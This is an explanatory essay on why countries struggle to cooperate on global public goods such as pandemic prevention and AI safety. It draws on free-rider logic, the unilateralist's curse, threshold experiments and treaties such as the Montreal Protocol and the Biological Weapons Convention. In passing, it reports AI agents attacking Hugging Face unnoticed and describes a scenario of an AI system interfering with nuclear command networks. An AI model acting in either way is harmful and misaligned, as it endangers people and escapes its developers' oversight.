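Suppose ten equal countries can each spend $1 billion on watching for new pathogens. Every $1 billion prevents $3 billion of losses, spread evenly across the ten. A country's own $1 billion saves it only $300 million, so it loses $700 million by paying, whatever the others do. If all ten paid, each would spend $1 billion and avoid $3 billion of losses, a net gain of $2 billion, but none will pay if each follows its own interest.

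A national government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. There is no world government to do the same, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Countries have to pay voluntarily, so an agreement lasts only if it gives each of them a reason to keep it.

A large country may pay anyway. If one of the ten suffered 40% of the losses, it would get back $1.2 billion for every $1 billion it spent. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. A country acting alone would still tend to do too little, because it would ignore the 60% of the benefits that go to others.

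### When one country can undo the work of the rest

Free riding harms some public goods more than others. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* classifies these goods partly by whose efforts matter, and three of its types are especially relevant here.

| What safety depends on | Example | What happens if one country in ten does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Research on controlling AI | The world keeps most of the benefit |
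| The weakest participant | DNA synthesis screening | The world may lose most of the benefit |
| Nobody going ahead | Not releasing an organism that spreads by itself | Nothing, because doing nothing is what safety requires; one release causes the harm |

In the pathogen-monitoring example, the benefit depends on total effort, so the world loses a tenth of it if one country refuses. Disease eradication depends on the weakest participant, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again. According to the task force's report, smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war.

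Screening is similar, because a buyer rejected by one supplier can try another. If a buyer tries suppliers in ten countries, and each country has a 90% chance of stopping the order, the chance that all ten stop it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If nine countries stopped every order and the tenth didn't screen at all, the buyer would always succeed. A rich country may therefore gain more by paying for screening in the weakest country than by perfecting its own.

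### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if every country wants what is best for the world. Suppose releasing an engineered mosquito would do more harm than good, and ten countries could release it. Each studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

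*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The most optimistic country decides for everyone, and the more countries there are, the more likely it is that one of them is far too optimistic. In the paper's model, each country's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single country has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four countries and 97% with twenty.

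Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 19th century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Countries can reduce the problem by sharing their reasoning, demanding stronger evidence before acting alone, or letting the group decide. If the ten countries released the mosquito only after a majority vote, at least six of them would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 if their mistakes are independent. But if they all relied on the same study, and it had a 10% chance of being wrong, the risk would be 10% with or without a vote.

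A country that loses the vote can still argue that the others are wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Requiring all ten countries to agree would create the opposite problem. If the release were beneficial and each country had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one would block it would also be 65%. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends independent action and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else. Independent action, like other trial and error, works best when people can correct their mistakes, so this defence is weaker for releases that nobody can recall, such as mosquitoes or model weights.

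### An experiment with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg suspected that countries fail to cooperate partly because they do not know where the danger begins. To test this, they put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost money, which the researchers called a catastrophe. A separate €20 ensured that no student lost their own money.

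Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number between 100 and 200 chosen at the end by a computerised wheel. The loss was either €15 or an amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of their own. Everyone could see these figures, but they were not binding.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
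|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, the groups proposed and pledged more but bought only about half of what they had pledged. The loss was certain in 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, which also lost when the wheel was spun.

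When the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Only 18% did so when the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, and 25% when both were uncertain.

### Why the location of the threshold matters

If a group is about to buy exactly the 150 chips it needs, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and pays its buyer €0.05. But the group then misses the threshold, and the student loses at least €10. It hardly matters whether the loss is €10 or €20, since both are far more than €0.95.

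If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by at most 1 percentage point. With a €15 loss, that is worth up to €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back from the chip. A chip that costs €1 is therefore worth at most €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole, so students again have a reason to free-ride. Each student would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought all their chips, and with €16 if nobody had bought any.

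Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how uncertain the threshold could be before cooperation broke down. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, buying one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it makes sense only if €15/R is at least €0.95, so R can be no more than about 15.8.

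The results fit this prediction well. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss.

The limit of 15.8 applies only to the numbers in this game. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would have given students a reason to cooperate even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, provided they trusted each other to cooperate. The average size of the damage therefore matters a great deal, although uncertainty around that average matters little if people agree on it. Governments that expect an AI catastrophe to be extremely damaging may have reason to act even if they don't know where the danger begins.

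### Would an early warning help?

Governments may learn more as a danger approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this would help. The experiment put 240 people in groups of six. Each person received $40 and could pay up to $4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. After the fifth round, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold.

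| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 42% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $108 and $132 | 61% |

The wider warning did not help. The narrower one led people to contribute more in the second half of the game, but there were only ten groups of each kind, so the increase from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Even with the narrower warning, people gave about $20.70 on average, when $22 each would have guaranteed success, and only two of the ten groups reached that level.

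### From student games to governments

The experiments show that people can understand a danger, promise to prevent it and still fail because each gains by holding back, but they cannot show how often governments will fail. The students knew the odds, had equal resources and gained nothing from another player's loss. None of this is true of governments dealing with AI. Its effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change and more entangled with national strategic interests, according to IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Governments also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, whereas every student knew that missing the threshold would be expensive.

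In other ways, governments have better prospects than the students in the 2012 experiment, who made one binding choice and could not punish anyone. Governments can negotiate for years, watch what others do and agree on penalties.

The games best fit dangers that build up through many people's actions. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of antibiotic use, which may make a disease resistant once use passes an unknown level. The games are a poor model of an engineered pathogen that one laboratory could release. AI has features of both kinds of danger, since many companies contribute to the pace of progress but one of them could release a dangerous model.

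Governments can also agree on a limit when nobody knows where the danger begins. A ban on creating mirror bacteria, for instance, makes it fairly clear what counts as a violation. But breaking an agreed rule does not automatically cause a disaster, so governments need another way to deter violations.

Free riding may also become less tempting over time. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) argues that cutting emissions is no longer always against a country's own interest. Early support for renewable energy has lowered its price, which makes it easier for other countries to follow. A country that paid for cheap DNA screening software or better tools for monitoring AI might have a similar effect. Such funding would help less with measures whose main drawback is delay, such as a limit on the pace of AI development.

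### Why voters may not reward prevention

Prevention may benefit a country without benefiting its leaders. Suppose a programme lowers the yearly chance of a severe pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. It has less than a 1% chance of preventing one during a four-year term, and if it does, nobody can tell. The costs are much easier to see, because a company required to screen orders or delay a product knows what it is losing. It can lobby against the requirement, while the people who benefit are spread across the population.

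In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American voters respond to spending on natural disasters. They compared spending, damage and votes across more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's share of the vote there by about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

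Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness reduced damage by $7.37 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in total. The first figure has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the $1 spent. At these rates, spending $27 million on relief would win about 1,000 votes, while spending it on preparedness would prevent about $400 million of damage and win no votes. These are averages, so additional projects might achieve less if the government had already funded the best ones.

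There is only weak evidence that countries do too little because voters are short-sighted. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the projects began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This suggests that people respond to help they receive personally, which is discouraging for pandemic monitoring and AI testing because neither pays anyone directly.

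Later research is more hopeful. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its benefits, not because they had never experienced a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research suggesting that politicians underestimate public support for preparedness.

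These findings may be compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. People may support preparedness when a researcher asks about it but give politicians no credit for it when they vote. If so, politicians might win more votes by explaining what a programme does and what it is likely to save. Explaining this may be harder for AI and engineered pathogens than for floods, because voters have seen the damage floods do.

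### Disagreement about risk, cost and rank

A government may contribute little because it believes the risk is small. Suppose its share of a safety programme costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost the country $500 billion. Officials will want to pay if they expect the programme to lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, but will consider it a waste of money if they expect a reduction of 0.01 points.

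Governments also disagree about who should pay. Only a few countries develop frontier AI, and most others use models made elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as a shared responsibility must not make leading developers and their governments less accountable. They also want safety requirements to still allow uses of AI that reduce poverty.

How much a country pays can depend heavily on the payment rule. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in a large dataset of AI supercomputers, but only about 4% of the world's population. If countries split the cost of a $10 billion programme by their share of that computing power, so that each paid for its part in creating the risk, the United States would pay about $7.5 billion. If they split it by population, so that each paid the same amount per person protected, the United States would pay about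 $400 million.

Negotiators could instead ask the countries in most danger to pay the others to act. Some scholars have argued that this may be the only feasible kind of climate treaty, because no country would join one that left it worse off. Bangladesh might then have to compensate the United States for cutting emissions. Many philosophers object, and Steel and colleagues add that the idea's supporters underestimate how much climate change threatens rich countries.

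Limits on technology can also affect which country leads. Suppose the leading country's AI scores 100 points and a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a year. The rival is two years behind. An agreement that halved both countries' pace would put it four years behind, while a ceiling of 120 points would let it catch up in four years. The rival therefore has a reason to reject the slower pace, and the leader to reject the ceiling, even if both believe either agreement would make the world safer.

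Blomquist and colleagues point out that some AI safety research also makes AI more capable. A government might therefore keep even a useful safety method secret to stop a military rival from gaining those capabilities.

### Are the promises sincere?

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of scientists meeting in Venice called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing the risks. The scientists could not commit any government to spending money or restricting a company. When governments make similar statements, it can be hard to tell whether they intend to act.

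Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. A promise of this kind can still be believable if the speaker would gain by keeping it once others believed it. The students' pledges met this condition when the students knew the threshold, but not when it was uncertain. In the uncertain versions, many students said they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Even so, most students in every version said they did not feel betrayed.

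A broken promise is therefore only weak evidence that the government that made it was lying. The government may want every country to act but refuse to act alone, much as leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if their competitors did.

Measures a government takes at its own expense, without waiting for others, are better evidence of its intentions. The US policy on DNA screening is a mixed example. It restricts federally funded researchers regardless of what other countries do, but it doesn't cover private buyers.

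## What separates international agreements that worked from those that failed?

Some international agreements have given countries good enough reasons to join and keep their promises, and others have not. Four questions help compare them.

| Agreement | Can members check compliance? | Does staying out cost more than joining? | Do substitutes exist? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | Mostly | Yes, because of trade limits | Yes, for most uses | Each country, with help for poorer ones |
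| MARPOL tanker standards (1973 and 1978) | Yes, in port | Yes, because ports can refuse ships | Yes, cleaner ships | Shipowners and their customers |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No | No | Yes, other weapons | Each country, but it costs little |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Undecided | Not so far | Few | In dispute |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters by itself.

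### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1999. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, and members have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

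The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from buying non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Without these limits, a country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs and taken customers from countries that had given them up. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade these goods with. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the rules anyway to avoid the restrictions.

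China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and should help pay for more expensive substitutes. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to cover the additional cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

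When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, good substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not ready. DuPont, the largest producer, had said the year before that it could develop some in about five years if there was a market for them, and the treaty created that market. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to cut those too.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, and the decision binds all of them without a new round of ratification. The original goal was to halve CFCs by 1999, but by 1992 members had agreed to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996.

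Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and trade, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. Discovering the violation still took years, and this method would not work for secret laboratories or AI training runs, which leave no similar trace in the atmosphere.

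The economics of protecting the ozone layer were also unusually favourable. US officials estimated in the 1980s that the treaty's limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. A government whose benefits are 65 times its costs has little reason to free-ride. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a limit on AI.

### Tanker standards that spread through ports

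Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable, then pump the oily water back into the sea. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil they could discharge and where, but inspectors could rarely catch a ship breaking those limits in mid-ocean.

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) regulated the ships themselves. It required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which an inspector can see in any port. Members can detain a ship that breaks the rules, even if it is registered in a country that never joined.

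Each country that requires tankers to have the extra tanks makes it easier for other countries to require them too. Suppose a tanker earns $2 million a year from trade with each of ten countries, and the tanks cost its owner $5 million a year. If two countries require the tanks, the owner would rather give up $4 million a year in earnings than pay $5 million. Once a third country requires them, the owner would lose $6 million by refusing, so it installs the tanks. The remaining seven countries can then adopt the rule without losing this ship's trade, because it already complies.

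A large country can prompt stricter international rules by setting its own or threatening to. In 1977, the United States threatened to impose its own standards on tankers entering its ports, and governments tightened MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, the following year. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States required double hulls on tankers in 1990, and an international rule followed in 1992. MARPOL's members now register about 99% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

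The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all tankers installed the equipment, although owners had often ignored the old discharge limits. By rough estimates, the oil that tankers released in normal operation fell from about 1.1 million tonnes a year in the early 1970s to 160,000 in 1989. High oil prices helped by giving owners another reason not to waste cargo. MARPOL has worked less well where compliance depends on what a crew does at sea. In 2016, for instance, a cruise company agreed to pay $40 million after its crew used a hidden pipe to dump oily waste.

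### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. About 190 countries belong to it, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. Its leaders considered them unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so they thought they could accept a ban they could not verify. The Soviet Union also signed the ban, then expanded its programme in secret. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated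 meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.

Members began negotiating a system of checks in 1995. By 2001, they had a draft under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive random visits and face investigations if others suspected them. The United States rejected the draft that July and gave three main reasons:

- The checks would not catch a determined cheat, because a factory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to make weapons.
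- Inspectors might learn about the country's defences against biological attack.
- They might also learn the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.

If inspectors visited a random 5% of declared sites each year, a secret programme at a declared site would have about a 40% chance of a visit within ten years, and the inspectors might still miss it. A programme at an undeclared site would have no chance of a random visit. Supporters of the draft replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The US objections were good reasons not to treat a clean inspection as proof of innocence, but they were weaker reasons to reject inspections altogether.

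Commercial secrecy did not stop a similar system for chemical weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit private factories, under procedures that limit what they can see. Members also restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the treaty. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Biological weapons are also harder to find than chemical ones, because a programme can start with a vial of bacteria and grow more.

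Talks on strengthening the biological weapons treaty resumed in a working group that is due to report to a conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed about transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. Countries fought over the same issue in the talks that collapsed in 2001.

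The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years. The treaty has made biological weapons hard for any government to defend in public. But most governments may never have wanted them, so it is difficult to tell how much the treaty itself achieved.

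### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. It cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, and at least 60 countries then ratify the agreement.

The dispute dates back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because it expected foreign companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the new agreement, countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments to distribute as they made them, and would donate at least half of that share.

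Poorer countries want firm obligations before they hand over samples. Drug companies and many rich countries worry that complicated conditions would slow research in an emergency. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports signs of convergence but no consensus. Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who helped lead the talks on the main agreement, has returned to help lead those on the annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

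In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International argues that access to pathogens gives poorer countries little leverage, because a company can often obtain a virus or its sequence elsewhere and it may be impossible to prove which sample led to a vaccine. He would require companies to share their products as a condition of approval and sale, because manufacturers cannot avoid that step.

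This proposal resembles MARPOL, since a company would have to meet the standard to reach its customers. It could even affect companies in the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026. But a port can turn a dirty tanker away and wait for a cleaner one, whereas a government that rejected a vaccine during a pandemic would endanger its own people. Companies might therefore doubt that governments would refuse them. Governments could make the threat more convincing by signing contracts before a pandemic, when refusing a company would do less harm.

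### Present efforts on DNA and AI

Governments are now trying several arrangements for synthetic biology and AI, and researchers have proposed others.

| Effort | Can others check compliance? | Does staying out cost more than joining? | Do substitutes exist? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening through the US market | Partly, through tests of screening services | Yes, for suppliers with enough US sales | Yes, screened DNA works just as well | Suppliers and their customers |
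| US-China incident channel | No | No penalty, but both gain from avoiding a war by mistake | Not needed | Both governments, at little cost |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | There are no limits to check | No | Not needed | The UN and its donors |
| Limits on AI training | Partly, for very large training runs | Not yet | Only for some uses | Undecided |

Hopkins suggests that access to the US market could spread DNA screening around the world without a treaty. Suppose a foreign supplier earns 20% profit on its sales and would spend $2 million a year to screen every order. If buyers covered by the US rules account for $25 million of its annual sales, losing them would cost it $5 million in profit, so it will screen. If they account for only $5 million, it would lose $1 million and has no reason to comply.

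DNA screening may spread less completely than tanker standards did, because a supplier could screen American orders and turn the software off for others, whereas a tanker carries its extra tanks to every port. US officials could prevent this by certifying only suppliers that screen all customers worldwide. Hopkins also recommends aligning the rules with international technical standards, which would let other countries adopt them without writing their own. Nobody has yet offered poorer countries the kind of financial help that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

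When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered steps like these important.

The main benefit would be to keep leaders from mistaking an accident for an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other country is responsible. A prompt and believable warning could prevent a war, so each government would have a strong reason to send one.

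As of mid-November, however, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also cannot report an incident that its companies have not noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Even when a channel exists, the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that officials should establish regular contact before an emergency.

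**The UN panel and dialogue.** In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot tell governments what to do.

Expert panels also advise the members of the Montreal Protocol, who can turn the panels' findings into binding limits. The AI panel has no treaty to inform, but its work could still help countries agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, which they would need to do before negotiating a limit. The US vote suggests that the United States, which has the most computing power, may give the panel's findings little weight.

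**Limits on AI training.** Large training runs are easier to find than biological weapons programmes because they need many specialised chips. A run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. They would use about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce both numbers, but the data centre would still be hard to hide.

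In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what the chips are doing:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know where they are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps records of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
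4. Inspectors compare fingerprints from a random sample of chips with those records and repeat short parts of the training to confirm that the records are true.

If a secret AI training run used 1,000 of 100,000 known chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used. They would miss a run on chips they did not know about. They would also have to examine company records without exposing trade secrets, a problem that helped end the biological weapons talks.

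A limit on computing power becomes easier to evade as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 32,000 chips would need about 1,400 after three years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities, and negotiators would need a way to revise the limit quickly, as parties to the Montreal Protocol can.

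The United States could use access to advanced chips as an incentive, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade. It would supply chips to China if China accepted inspections and withhold them otherwise. But Amodei, who wants to work with China on safety, also wants to maintain export controls. If China could not get the chips either way, the controls might slow it down but would give it no reason to sign an agreement.

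### Can rivals make an agreement work?

People who think an agreement with China is unworkable can point to the Soviet Union, which signed a weapons ban and secretly built the banned weapons. A hidden AI programme might bring an even larger advantage, so each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other. The United States would also have to give up part of a lead of perhaps 6 to 12 months in exchange for promises it could only partly check. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained even after the friendly summit in November 2026.

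This is a strong argument against a treaty that relies on trust to limit the most capable models, but a weaker one against agreements that each side would want to keep even if it distrusted the other. Neither government gains from an AI system that starts a nuclear war, and either can warn the other about an accident without revealing a model's weights. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder progress.

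American and Chinese security experts have proposed keeping AI away from nuclear systems and requiring human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Some of this may already be happening. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping this promise, but each has its own reasons not to let software start a war.

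Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while having "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Better tests would make both countries safer without requiring either to slow down. Such tests would therefore do little about the pace of development, which worries many supporters of a broader agreement.

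Some people expect broader limits only after something goes badly wrong. *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* argues that nearly all international governance has followed harm, citing the bombing of Hiroshima and the ozone hole. The ozone case only partly fits, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the hole, mainly to prevent cancers that had not yet occurred. However, they did have a visible warning, and replacements for CFCs were feasible.

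Narrow agreements can also prepare the way for broader ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972, they agreed to limits on nuclear weapons that each could check by satellite, and in 1987 they accepted inspectors at each other's missile bases. Bitter rivals can therefore learn to verify an agreement, but these two took 24 years. If Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could become dangerous, rivals today would need to move much faster.
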